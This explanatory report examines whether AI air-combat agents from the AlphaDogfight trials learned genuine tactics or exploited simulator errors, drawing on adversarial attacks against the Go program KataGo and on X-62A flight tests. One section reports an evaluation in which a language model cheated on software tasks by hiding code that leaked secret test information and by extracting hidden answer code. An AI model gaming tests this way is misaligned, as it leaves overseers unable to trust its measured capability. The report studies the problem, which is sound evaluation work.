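The grandmasters and the Go player each learned a surprising tactic from a machine. In chess, the tactic was supposed to work because of the position, but in Go it worked because of a defect in the opponent. If people can learn a tactic, it doesn't need a computer's speed or precision, which would be valuable to know about a head-on gunshot. But the tactic may still fail against an opponent without such a defect.

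KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their work in 2022. Ordinary opponents, including copies of KataGo itself, had not played badly in the particular way that exposes the weaknesses. A long winning record against such opponents was therefore weak evidence of how KataGo would do against someone looking for its mistakes.

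### Why the repairs kept failing

Human beginners can learn to defend against the ring attack, but extra training did not give KataGo a reliable defense. In December 2022, its developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it won 47% of its games even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

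Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later repairs in the same way. They also built their own defended version of KataGo by alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against the repaired programs.

| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
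|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

Every repaired version still had an exploitable weakness, but the rows don't form a fair ranking because the attackers had different amounts of training and KataGo looked ahead by different amounts. Tseng and colleagues also found an entirely new attack against the December 2023 version, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no good reason. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

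The nine rounds of training show why the choice of opponent matters. At moderate settings, the final program beat all eight earlier attackers, so testing it only against those would have suggested that the weakness was fixed. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, won four games out of five. It still captured a ring of stones, but the ring had a slightly different shape, which a human would have found no harder to handle.

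Tseng and colleagues then replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a very different one, and ring attacks beat that program too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an agent that plays only similar opponents may never encounter the positions it evaluates wrongly. Heron's league was more varied, but all its members trained in the same simulator.

### When the cheating is visible but the score is still uncertain

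In most of the cases so far, people wanted to know whether a particular tactic was genuine. A recent test of a language model shows that evaluators may be able to answer this and still not know how capable the system is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

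METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Both cases were fairly easy to classify as cheating once METR had detected what the model was doing.

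But METR still had to decide how to score these attempts, and the result depended almost entirely on that decision.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheat as a failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding cheats removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were the most informative. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

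Rescoring the AlphaDogfight final without the head-on hits would run into the same difficulty. The remaining hits would not show how Heron's agent would have flown if head-on shots had counted for nothing from the start.

METR instead relied on other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which led it to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. A better estimate from METR's own test would require rerunning the same tasks with the shortcuts closed.

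## Which tests would tell insight from exploitation, and what do the trials' own data show?

To test whether the AlphaDogfight agents relied on simulator shortcuts, an evaluator could correct the simulated gun, sensors and collision rules and rerun the fights. The evaluator could also change one assumption at a time, retrain the agents, move them to another simulator and give their opponents time to prepare. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The public record consists mostly of scores, and Heron's 5–0 win over Banger is compatible with a true win rate of only about 55%.

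### Changing one assumption at a time

A perturbation test changes one assumption of the simulator and measures whether a tactic still works. If the head-on gunshot is an insight, most of its advantage over conventional flying should survive each correction, whereas an exploit's advantage should collapse once the evaluator corrects the simulator error behind it.

Two aircraft flying at each other at 350 knots each close at 1,181 feet per second. Under the trials' damage formula, a shooter with perfect aim does 1.06 damage in the pass, just enough to kill. A conventional shot from 1,500 feet behind, at matching speed, kills in 1.7 seconds. The table gives illustrative calculations for both shots, not results from the trials.

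| Change to the simulator | Damage in one head-on pass | Time to kill from 1,500 ft behind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 1.7 s |
| Gun has no effect inside 1,000 ft | 0.68 | 1.7 s |
| Random aiming error of 0.3 degrees | 1.05 | 1.7 s |
| Random aiming error of 1 degree | 0.42 | 4.2 s |
| Cone a quarter as wide, perfect aim | 1.06 | 1.7 s |
| Cone a quarter as wide, error of 0.3 degrees | 0.31 | 5.7 s |
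| No damage from the front | 0 | 1.7 s |

Raising the minimum range to 1,000 feet reduces the damage in a full pass to 800/v, where v is the closing speed. A kill in one pass would then require both aircraft to fly at about 237 knots or less.

The aiming errors have two independent parts, up-down and left-right, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of σ degrees. If the cone reaches a degrees to each side, the chance that the target is inside it is

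1 − exp(−a² / 2σ²)

The trials' cone extended 1 degree to each side. The target stays inside it only 39% of the time with an error of 1 degree, but more than 99% of the time with an error of 0.3 degrees.

The head-on shot would still kill with only the narrow cone or only the 0.3-degree error, but the two changes together remove about 70% of the damage. Corrections are therefore worth testing in combination as well as singly.

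A similar problem arises in robotics. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) describes drones that learned to fly through narrow gaps. The researchers varied several conditions during training, then removed some of the variations to see which mattered. Randomising the delays in the drone's low-level controls made no significant difference to real-world performance when two other variations were in place, but it might matter without them.

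How quickly the aiming error changes matters as much as its size. If a 1-degree error fluctuates rapidly, every pass does about 0.42 damage and the target survives. If the error stays constant throughout each pass, 39% of passes do full damage and kill the target, while the rest do none. Real infrared cameras can also lose a target that has too little contrast with the sky, as Search (2025) notes in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*. An agent whose aim left the cone for the last fifth of a second would do 0.19 less damage, and the target would survive.

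Some corrections would barely change the results in this example. An ammunition limit would affect only fights with repeated exchanges, and a realistic bullet flight time would matter only against opponents that dodge or shoot back, so the evaluator would need to include such opponents.

A collision penalty requires deciding how to score a fight that destroys both aircraft. One of the two reward schemes in Emanuele Greco's thesis *ACE - Autonomous Combat Environment* (Politecnico di Milano, 2024–25) gives both agents zero if both crash or both are shot down. An agent trained this way has no more reason to avoid mutual destruction than to avoid a draw.

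Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If a head-on attack wins 80% of fights and loses 20%, it scores 0.6 on average. If conventional flying scores 0.3, the head-on attack would lose its advantage once half of its passes ended in collisions scored as 0, or about 19% ended in collisions scored as −1.

Banning damage from the front is different because it makes the simulator less realistic. A real gun can damage an oncoming aircraft. The head-on shot would fail under this rule whether or not it was an exploit, so its failure wouldn't be evidence either way. The ban is still useful for measuring how well the agent fights without the shot it uses most.

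The same caution applies to the minimum range. A real gun works at 800 feet, and the reason to stop shooting at a longer range is to avoid a collision. Perturbation tests can show that a tactic depends on an assumption, but showing that the assumption is false requires data about real guns, sensors and aircraft.

Before attributing a change in the score to a simulator correction, the evaluator should measure how much scores vary without one. Tiny rounding differences turned some of Lockheed Martin's wins into losses, so a sensible control would repeat all the fights with only a trivial change in rounding. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 80% to 70%, an evaluator needs about 290 independent fights with each version of the simulator.

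### Freezing the agent or retraining it

The evaluator can run each test on a frozen agent, which keeps the neural network it had in the trials, to see whether its existing behaviour depends on the old assumption. The evaluator can also run the test on an agent retrained with the corrected simulator, to see whether it would rediscover the head-on attack by trial and error without that assumption.

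| | Retrained agent attacks head-on | Retrained agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Frozen agent still wins** | The tactic probably doesn't need the old assumption | The tactic still works, but training preferred another or missed this one |
| **Frozen agent loses** | The tactic may be sound, but the agent had tuned it to the old assumption | The tactic probably depended on the old assumption |

A frozen agent can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its tactics. *BVR Sim* (2026), which introduces a simulator for air combat beyond visual range, tested frozen agents in five types of aircraft, with 960 fights for each combination. An agent trained only in the F-16 won 80% of its fights in an F-22 when the researchers adapted the flight controller to that aircraft, but none when they left the controller on its F-16 settings. The agent was the same both times, so the failure is weak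 evidence about the quality of its tactical decisions.

The same experiment shows why every comparison should include a conventional tactic. The F-16 agent's win rate fell from 53% in its own aircraft to 47% in an F-15, but a hand-written policy's win rate fell from 32% to 4%, so the agent's lead grew from 21 percentage points to 44. *BVR Sim* presents these archived results as evidence about the controller, not as a comparison of training methods over repeated runs.

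An apparently harmless input can also cause a failure. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an agent that flew a small interceptor aircraft and at first received the time since the start of the engagement as an input. In real flights the software ran continuously while a person switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the elapsed time soon exceeded any value from training and the agent behaved unpredictably. The input had never helped its decisions, and the researchers removed it.

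Retraining avoids some of these problems, but it is slow. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's lower-level policies took up to a month to train and the selector up to a week. It would make sense to test the frozen agent with each correction first, then retrain for those that change the result.

Retraining would have to be repeated, because Greco found that his agents' results depended strongly on how training began, as well as on the rewards, scenarios and opponents. One retrained agent that never attacks head-on may have missed a good tactic by chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation if ten separately trained agents all avoid head-on attacks.

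The evaluator could also retrain the agent in many versions of the simulator at once, a technique called domain randomization. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical setup for racing drones. During training, the researchers varied thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10% and mass by up to 5%, and delayed the controls by up to 40 milliseconds. The agents then flew real drones without further training.

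Too much randomization can make an agent overcautious. In real flights reported in *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025), racing drones did better as the researchers reduced the randomization from 30% to 10%. With none, the drone no longer passed through the gates. The researchers tested each network on each drone in only three 12-second flights.

This kind of variation wouldn't have exposed the problem with the AlphaDogfight gun. An agent trained with 10% more or less drag would still have learned that a target nearly a degree off centre takes full damage. To test the head-on shot, the evaluator would have to vary the gun's width, minimum range and delay, and the accuracy of the data used to aim it. Pope and colleagues list domain randomization and imperfect information as future work.

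### Trying a second simulator

One test would be to try the tactic in a simulator that another team built without copying the first one's code or assumptions. The tactic should keep its advantage there if it reflects an insight, and lose it if it exploits a peculiarity of the first simulator.

An independent test is hard to set up because different simulators can share the same flight software. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes an environment for long-range air combat built on JSBSim, the flight software used in the trials. Greco also used JSBSim, and his dogfights, like those in the trials, have a weapon engagement zone. An agent that succeeded in all three environments could be relying on an error they share.

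Search's own environment has separate code for the F-16's flight. Its task is to fly down a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long, so an evaluator would have to add a gun and an opponent. He also lists HarFang3D, an open-source simulator that includes air-to-air combat, and the powerful private simulators of large defence companies.

For the head-on shot, independent models of the gun and sensors matter more than an independent model of the aerodynamics. Even then, two teams may rely on the same incomplete facts. Scukins and colleagues based their missile model on public estimates because real missile performance is highly classified. A second team using the same estimates could repeat any mistake in them.

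Disagreement between simulators would also need careful interpretation. Scukins and colleagues warn that small changes in equipment performance may drastically change the outcome of air combat. If a head-on attack wins in one simulator and loses in another, the cause may be a legitimate difference between two aircraft. The evaluator would have to trace the disagreement to a particular assumption and check that assumption against measurements.

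A strange behaviour can also survive the move to a new setting without being useful. The interceptor in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* constantly swung its nose from side to side, in both simulation and real flight. The swinging faded as the target appeared to get closer. The researchers suggested that it might widen the camera's effective field of view and help the aircraft find a target it had lost. They could test this reasonable guess by training an agent that never loses sight of its target. If that agent also swung its nose, the swinging would need another explanation.

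### Giving opponents time to prepare

Heron's agent faced opponents that had little chance to study it. An evaluator could freeze the agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it, as researchers did with Go programs. If the head-on attack is sound, the new opponent should struggle to do better than an even exchange. An easy, reliable counter would suggest that the attack worked mainly because earlier opponents defended badly.

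Greco trained two agents against each other through self-play, and the results were one-sided. In ten evaluation fights, one agent landed an average of 15 shots per fight and the other 1.7. He attributes the gap to an advantage that one agent developed and the other never fully countered. The gap may be due as much to a weak training partner as to a strong tactic.

Lockheed's data also show that the ranking of tactics depends on the opponent. Its conservative shooter won an average of 28 fights out of 100 against the team's most aggressive agents and 22 against its most defensive ones. The aggressive shooter averaged 19 wins against the aggressive agents and 22 against the defensive ones. Pope and colleagues add that the aggressive shooter did better from head-to-head offensive positions, while the component that tried to get behind its opponent did better from neutral starts, which were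 used in the fights against pilots. They don't give figures for this comparison, but the result is a reason to doubt that shooting first was always the best choice, even with the trials' gun.

A trained opponent can't reveal an error that affects both sides. In the original simulator, damage was instantaneous, so no opponent could learn to dodge bullets in flight. The head-on attack might look unbeatable because the simulator left out the best defense against it. The opponent might also beat a good tactic by exploiting a different error. Repeating the test in the corrected simulator would help with both problems.

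Human pilots need time to prepare as well, partly because, as GTRI pointed out, they don't normally train in virtual reality. A fairer test would let several pilots practise against the frozen agent until their results stopped improving, and count only the fights after that. A large fall in the agent's win rate would mean that much of its advantage had come from surprise or the unfamiliar headset. If the agent kept winning, those explanations would become less likely, but the pilots would still have practised only against the simulated gun.

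### Teaching the tactic to pilots

Researchers could also test whether pilots can use the head-on shot themselves. One group of pilots could study the agent's attacks while another spent the same number of hours on ordinary practice. Both groups would then fight new opponents in the original simulator and in the corrected one.

If the tactic is an insight that people can use, the pilots who studied it should gain an advantage in both simulators and be able to say when it will fail, for example when the opponent is too fast or the target data are too poor. If they gain an advantage only in the original simulator, they have learned to exploit its errors, as a human Go player learned to exploit a defect in KataGo.

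If the lesson raised the win rate from 50% to 70%, the experiment would need about 93 independent fights per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fights by the same pilot aren't fully independent, so the experiment would need more than 93.

If pilots failed to learn the shot, that wouldn't prove it was an exploit, because the shot might demand steadier aim than a person can manage. The agent's design could help the evaluator identify why they failed. *The intersection between Machine Learning & Guidance, Navigation, and Controls (GNC)* (Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that Aurora, another finalist, divided into components such as "Snapper" and "Tracker". Records of which component was flying would let pilots study one skill at a time. Heron's agent had no such division, so pilots would have to work from its flight paths.

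### What five wins can prove

Heron won all five of its fights against Banger. If its true chance of winning each fight was p, and the fights were independent, the chance of five wins was p⁵. The lowest value of p that gives a 5–0 result at least 5% of the time is

0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

Heron's 5–0 win puts the one-sided 95% lower bound on its win rate at about 55%. The true rate could easily be much higher, but even if the two opponents were evenly matched, a particular side would win 5–0 in one of every 32 matches on average. Raising the lower bound to 90% would take 29 straight wins.

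The fights weren't independent, since Banger flew all of them and changed his approach as he learned. Results from one pilot also can't show how much pilots differ. If five pilots each flew 20 fights, and differences between pilots accounted for a tenth of the variation in results, those 100 fights would give only about as much information as 34 independent ones.

Heron's record against other agents is much stronger statistically. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 deaths, a success rate of 93%, and the same kind of calculation puts the lower bound at about 90%. But all those fights used the same gun, so more fights would give a more precise estimate of Heron's success in that simulator but no better evidence about real combat.

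Some official claims went well beyond the score. Javorsek's slides, *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (2021), list as "not debatable" that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary that has it. This may be true, but the trials didn't test it, because no AI-assisted pilot took part. The same slides quote Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, whose claim fits the evidence better. He said only that algorithms had shown they could outperform humans in virtual dogfights.

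### Did other agents beat the same pilot?

Heron's was apparently not the only agent to beat a pilot. In their first account of Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, Pope and colleagues call it "one of four agents" to defeat a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, and give its score as 5–0. Their later version repeats the score but drops the remark about four agents. Both versions say that the four teams in the knockout had the chance to play the graduate in a "best of 5" match, so the four winners were presumably Heron, Lockheed, Aurora and PhysicsAI.

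Other sources mention only Heron's match. DeMay and colleagues write that the champion competed against a human pilot, and Janes' *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* describes the knockout as a contest for the right to face him. Javorsek's slides list "Top Performer AI vs Human Pilot" for the last day. But Javorsek co-authored both Lockheed papers, so he probably didn't mean that no other match took place. Most likely, Heron's was the official match and the others were extra matches the organisers didn't publicise.

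The pilot was probably Banger in every case, though no source confirms it. Banger had recently graduated from the Weapons Instructor Course, and Pope and colleagues refer to "the" instructor pilot, as if all four agents had faced the same person. They also describe the same virtual-reality cockpit. Alert 5's brief news item *AI beats F-16 pilot 5:0 in AlphaDogfight Trials* describes Heron's opponent as a pilot from the course. But Pope and colleagues never give a call sign, and one sentence in the later version mentions mistakes by "human pilots" in the plural.

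The order of Banger's matches is also unknown. If he flew against the other finalists before Heron, he had more practice against head-on shots than the broadcast suggested, which would make Heron's win more impressive. If he flew against them after Heron, Lockheed's 5–0 win was against a pilot who had already learned from Heron.

| Agent | Place in the knockout | Published result against the pilot |
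|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1st | 5–0 |
| Lockheed Martin | 2nd | 5–0 |
| Aurora | 3rd | Apparently won; score not given |
| PhysicsAI | 4th | Apparently won; score not given |

In their slides, Hussain and colleagues report Aurora's third place but no match against a pilot. A best-of-five match can end 3–2, so the missing scores might be much closer than 5–0. If we treat the two known results as ten independent fights by equally good agents, the lower bound on their win rate rises to 74%. But the fights probably involved a single pilot, in which case even 74% overstates the evidence.

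The Lockheed result is more useful for judging Heron's style. Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, also beat the pilot 5–0, though it tended to break off at about 800 feet, where Heron's agent kept shooting. So an agent could beat him without pressing the attack to the last few hundred feet, which is the part of Heron's attack that depends most on the apparent lack of a collision penalty.

This doesn't show that head-on shots in general reflect insight rather than exploitation, because PHANG-MAN used them too, along with side shots and attacks from behind when the pilot's mistakes allowed them. Pope and colleagues don't say how much damage came from each kind of shot. PHANG-MAN also had the same generous gun model and perfect data as Heron's agent.

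If all four finalists did beat the pilot, that counts against any explanation that applies only to Heron. An explanation that covers all four becomes more likely, such as the gun, the perfect data, the pilot's unfamiliar headset or the general skill of well-trained software. Only further tests could separate these. For example, an evaluator could give all four agents noisy data, or replay their fights with a narrower gun cone, and see which still won.

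### What the teams tested

Lockheed published the most detailed tests of any team. It compared 13 versions of its agent. The version it chose had 134 more wins than losses, and the runner-up had 126 more. If the fights were independent, chance alone would typically shift each of these margins by about 14 if the comparison were repeated, so a gap of 8 doesn't show that the chosen version was better.

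Another pair of versions provides a rough check. They differed only in that one's selector used rounded numbers, and their totals were 111 and 98, a gap about as large as chance would produce.

The 13 versions differed in their rewards, components, starting positions and training, but they all fought with the same gun and the same perfect data. The comparison could help Lockheed choose an agent for the contest, but it couldn't show whether the agent's tactics depended on errors in the simulator. Lockheed's engineers nevertheless suggested that PHANG-MAN could suit real situations where survival matters most and nose-to-nose attacks aren't feasible. Banning damage from the front would have been a simple first test of that claim, but they don't report doing so.

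Unpublished tests may exist, because DeMay and colleagues drew some of their article from APL's final report to DARPA, which is marked "For Official Use Only". Testing the frozen agents would require the teams' trained networks, but much of the retraining would not, because JSBSim is open-source and Pope and colleagues have published the damage formula. Outside researchers could train new agents with the original gun and with corrected ones, then count how often agents trained with each gun learn to attack head-on.

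## What did flights of real aircraft confirm, and what did they leave untested?

Flights since 2022 have confirmed that agents trained in simulation can control a real fighter and manoeuvre safely near a crewed one. They have not settled the argument about the head-on gunshot, because the agents that fought a crewed F-16 had to obey training rules that forbid the shot, their guns were simulated, and their opponent sent them its position. Flights in 2026 used a real sensor instead of a transmitted position, but only for interceptions.

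### From team fights to a full-sized jet

Air Combat Evolution (ACE), the DARPA programme behind the trials, continued with more simulation. In February 2021 its teams flew two simulated F-16s against a single enemy, as The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* reported. Johns Hopkins APL, which again supplied the simulator, added a missile for longer-range targets. The agents also had to avoid shooting when a friendly aircraft might be in the way.

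A missile can end a fight before either aircraft comes within gun range, so an agent trained in these scrimmages presumably had less to gain from firing its gun at the merge. But the scrimmages couldn't test any of the simulator's physics. Colonel Javorsek, still in charge of ACE, said that earlier projects had often failed when they left simulation because their solutions were "over-reliant on digital artifacts". He had raised the same worry about Heron's agent.

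DARPA (2020) had scheduled the move to full-sized aircraft for 2023, after a phase with small uncrewed ones. APL put some of the algorithms onto its own small aircraft to prepare for the move. DARPA then skipped the planned small-aircraft phase, which saved a year or more, according to *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (DARPA, 2023).

This saving removed a chance to study head-on attacks. In a dogfight between small uncrewed aircraft, two agents could have flown straight at each other without endangering a pilot. The guns would still have been simulated, and the closing speeds would have been lower than a fighter's, but a few dozen such fights would have shown how often agents collide when they press an attack to the last few hundred feet.

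EpiSci, which had competed in the trials, combined a real aircraft with a simulated opponent. The Batch's *Phantom Menace* describes a pilot who flew over California against a virtual Chinese J-20, which EpiSci's agent controlled and he saw through an augmented-reality visor. The test checked that the agent could run on a computer small enough to carry and could use real signals from satellite navigation and motion sensors, but not whether it could fly a real aircraft. A pilot could practise head-on passes this way with no risk of colliding with the opponent, although a simulator would still decide whether his shots hit.

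### An F-16 that carries its own simulator

The full-sized aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School operates at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Its modified flight controls let it imitate other aircraft, from a large transport to a small Cessna. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes Que Harris, the Lockheed Martin engineer who led work on the flight controls, as saying that agents send the aircraft commands "as if they were sending commands into the simulated model of VISTA".

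Agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, APL and Shield AI, which had bought Heron Systems in 2021, first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. The aircraft was real, but its opponents and weapons were computer models. The flights therefore tested one assumption, that the simulator's F-16 behaved enough like a real one for an agent to control both. Ryan Hefron, who by then managed DARPA's ACE program, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he didn't describe. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it "critical" to fly the agents and find out how the simulator differed from live flight.

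The teams made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. Shield AI says in The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) that the teams changed 30,000 of those lines in one four-week period, and adjusted up to 8 million numbers in each agent's neural network.

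The flights were evidence that engineers could quickly repair an agent until it flew well. This is valuable for an air force, but it is a weaker result than an agent working in the air at the first attempt, with no changes after its simulator training. If one of the original agents had a habit that depended on a simulator error, the engineers could have trained the habit away between flights, and readers could not tell from the published totals.

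### Two weeks against a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16 for two weeks. It started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Defense News (2024) reports the X-62A began some of the fights at a disadvantage. Two pilots in its cockpit monitored the systems and switched between agents. Kohler, writing for the Air Force, says they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

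The official accounts say the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other "at 1,200 miles per hour". This must be their closing speed, about 600 mph each, because few pilots would dogfight at nearly twice the speed of sound. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* says the X-62A flew at Mach 2, which is probably a misunderstanding of that figure. It also places the 21 flights before the dogfights, but the Defense Department's total runs to the end of September 2023 and so includes them.

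Unlike the flights of December 2022, these fights tested the agents against a human opponent, who could do things that no agent in the training league had done. Early agents in the trials had coped badly with opponents that behaved unexpectedly. The X-62A's agents at least stayed safe near the human opponent, at high speed and from a variety of starting positions.

Hefron declined to say whether they also fought well because the results were classified, and he said the purpose had been to show that such tests could be safe. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on fights between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said, "The AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test," according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). He didn't specify whether he meant the flights or the simulations. Shield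 AI's co-founder Brandon Tseng has claimed that its agent wins 99.9% of engagements, but he didn't specify whether those were flights or simulations either.

Even an official score would be hard to interpret without the starting positions and the rules. An agent that begins behind its opponent should win most of the time. Before a live flight, Shield AI required an agent to get a kill in more than 90% of offensive fights and to lose fewer than 10% of defensive ones, according to the company's *Autonomy for the World*.

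The tests continued into 2024. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that on 2 May, Air Force Secretary Kendall rode in the X-62A while an agent pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 mph. His flight was a sign of how much the Air Force trusted the safety arrangements, but it produced no public information about tactics.

### How the agents came to obey the rules

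The agents of 2020 had learned no safety rules beyond staying above the hard deck. Hefron said the early simulations didn't even teach them "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Peterson observed that the simulated jet stayed within a crewed F-16's limits, but an agent could still overstress it without exceeding 9 G, because a fighter can usually withstand less G while rolling than in a steady turn.

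Before the live flights, the ACE teams added structural limits, rules for avoiding the ground and other aircraft, and the training rules that human pilots follow. In *The AI Test Force*, the school's commandant, James Valpiani, tells Prince that the teams trained agents to comply, then checked them in simulation and again in the air. APL also built software called ADOM that connected every agent to the aircraft. According to Johns Hopkins APL, it contained the simulated weapons, the training rules and the safety protocols. The X-62A also had its own automatic limits, called safety trips, with its two pilots as a further backup.

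According to Shield AI, the limits at which a live fight had to stop included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. The trials had a floor of 1,000 feet and no minimum separation. The live rules therefore excluded Banger's best defence, a low turning fight near that floor, as well as the close passes that Heron's agent had used against him.

The agents never broke the training rules during the test campaign, according to a speaker in DARPA's video quoted by The War Zone. Shield AI is a little more cautious, listing "near-zero safety violations" as a top priority of its flight tests. Nobody appears to have published a count of violations in simulation.

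A clean record over 21 flights is encouraging, but the sample is small. If every flight had the same independent 13% chance of a violation, 21 flights in a row would still be clean about 5% of the time. Even this estimate is generous, because the software changed constantly and the last flights tested different agents from the first. The safety switch also measures only what the pilots did. An automatic trip could have stopped an agent before a pilot needed to, and the official accounts don't include a count of those trips.

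A rule can also be enforced from outside the agent. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a program on the X-62A that compares the pilot's command with a safe backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The program continually predicts whether the backup would keep the aircraft within its limits. If the margin is large, it passes the pilot's command through unchanged. As the aircraft gets closer to a limit, it mixes in more of the backup, in a proportion set by a number λ from 0 (all pilot) to 1 (all backup).

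In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the program kept the aircraft within limits on G, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. A person, not an agent, was flying, and the limits didn't include distance from another aircraft. The design would still suit agents well, because it would keep the flight safe whatever an agent had learned, and a record of λ would show how often the agent had pushed against a limit. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a statement on EIN Presswire, says the Test Pilot School tested further rules in April 2026 to keep software within limits set by its users, but gives no figures.

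### Why the nose-to-nose passes didn't test the head-on gunshot

The rules and the geometry both make it very unlikely that the flights repeated Heron's tactic with real aircraft, despite the description "nose-to-nose."

The Air Force's manual tells an attacker to stop a head-on gun attack once the range is under 9,000 feet. At a closing speed of 1,200 mph, or 1,760 feet per second, the range would fall from 9,000 feet to 2,000 feet in about four seconds, and an agent that obeyed the manual could not shoot during that time.

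The separation limit would have prevented the attack even without a ban on shooting. Suppose that both aircraft fly at 600 mph with their noses on each other, and that each then makes an instant 9 G turn to its own right. Each follows a circle of radius

R = speed² / acceleration ≈ 2,670 feet

If they begin to turn when they are D feet apart, the closest they come is

√(D² + 4R²) − 2R

They must begin at about 3,400 feet to stay 1,000 feet apart, and at about 5,000 feet to stay 2,000 feet apart, the closest distance in the official accounts. The gun in the trials reached only 3,000 feet, so at this speed an agent would have had to stop pointing at its opponent before the gun could do any damage. If both aircraft flew at 350 knots, the agent could have kept aiming until about 2,400 feet, by which point the gun would have taken about 6% of the target's health.

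The ban was the right decision for these flights, because both aircraft carried people and the agents were new. It also made the agents more useful for peacetime training, where an opponent that ignored the rules would be unacceptable. But because of the ban, the X-62A flights produced no data on the disputed tactic.

The flights could have shown how much Heron's result depended on the head-on shot. If agents beat human pilots just as easily without that shot, the result depended less on it than it seemed. The classified scores from September 2023 might show whether the agents did.

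The gun also remained a computer model. APL's software calculated hits from the positions of two real aircraft. APL may have given the new model a narrower cone or a delay for the bullets' flight, but it hasn't published the formula. If it kept the old 2-degree cone, the live fights would have shown that an agent can point a real F-16 to within a degree of a real target, but a real cannon needs aim about four times as precise.

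The agents also kept their privileged information. Search, an Air Force test pilot, explains that an agent on the X-62A received all the data it needed from its opponent, so it did not have to find the opponent with sensors. The data amounts to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas a fighter's sensors can produce megabits every second. Real transmissions can arrive late or contain small errors, so the information was probably a little worse than in the trials. But the opponent could not hide, jam a radar or give a false position.

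One published detail suggests that a habit from simulation worked poorly in real flight. Shield AI says the pilots in early flights found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They recommended a rule of thumb that tied the agent's closing speed to its distance from the target, which the engineers built into the training. The company says precision and safety improved immediately.

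In an attack from behind, closing more slowly gives the pursuer more time to aim. At a closing speed of 200 knots, it takes three seconds to go from 2,000 feet to the 1,000-foot limit, where it has to break off. At 50 knots it would have nearly 12 seconds. Heron's agent had been aggressive too, and its developers now worked for Shield AI, but the correction isn't enough to judge the trials by, because the company doesn't say that the attacks were head-on and gives no figures. The old behaviour may have been a poor way to fight, or only awkward for an agent that had to stop at 1,000 feet.

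### Real sensors and simulated missiles

Later tests replaced more of the simulation with real equipment, but the gun remained simulated. The table shows what was real in each series of X-62A flights.

| Flights | Opponent or threat | Where the agent's data came from | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Computer-generated aircraft | Simulation | Simulated |
| September 2023 | Crewed F-16 | The F-16 itself | Simulated |
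| Autumn 2025 | Incoming missile | Simulation | Simulated |
| April 2026 | T-38 jet trainer | Infrared sensor on the X-62A | None reported |

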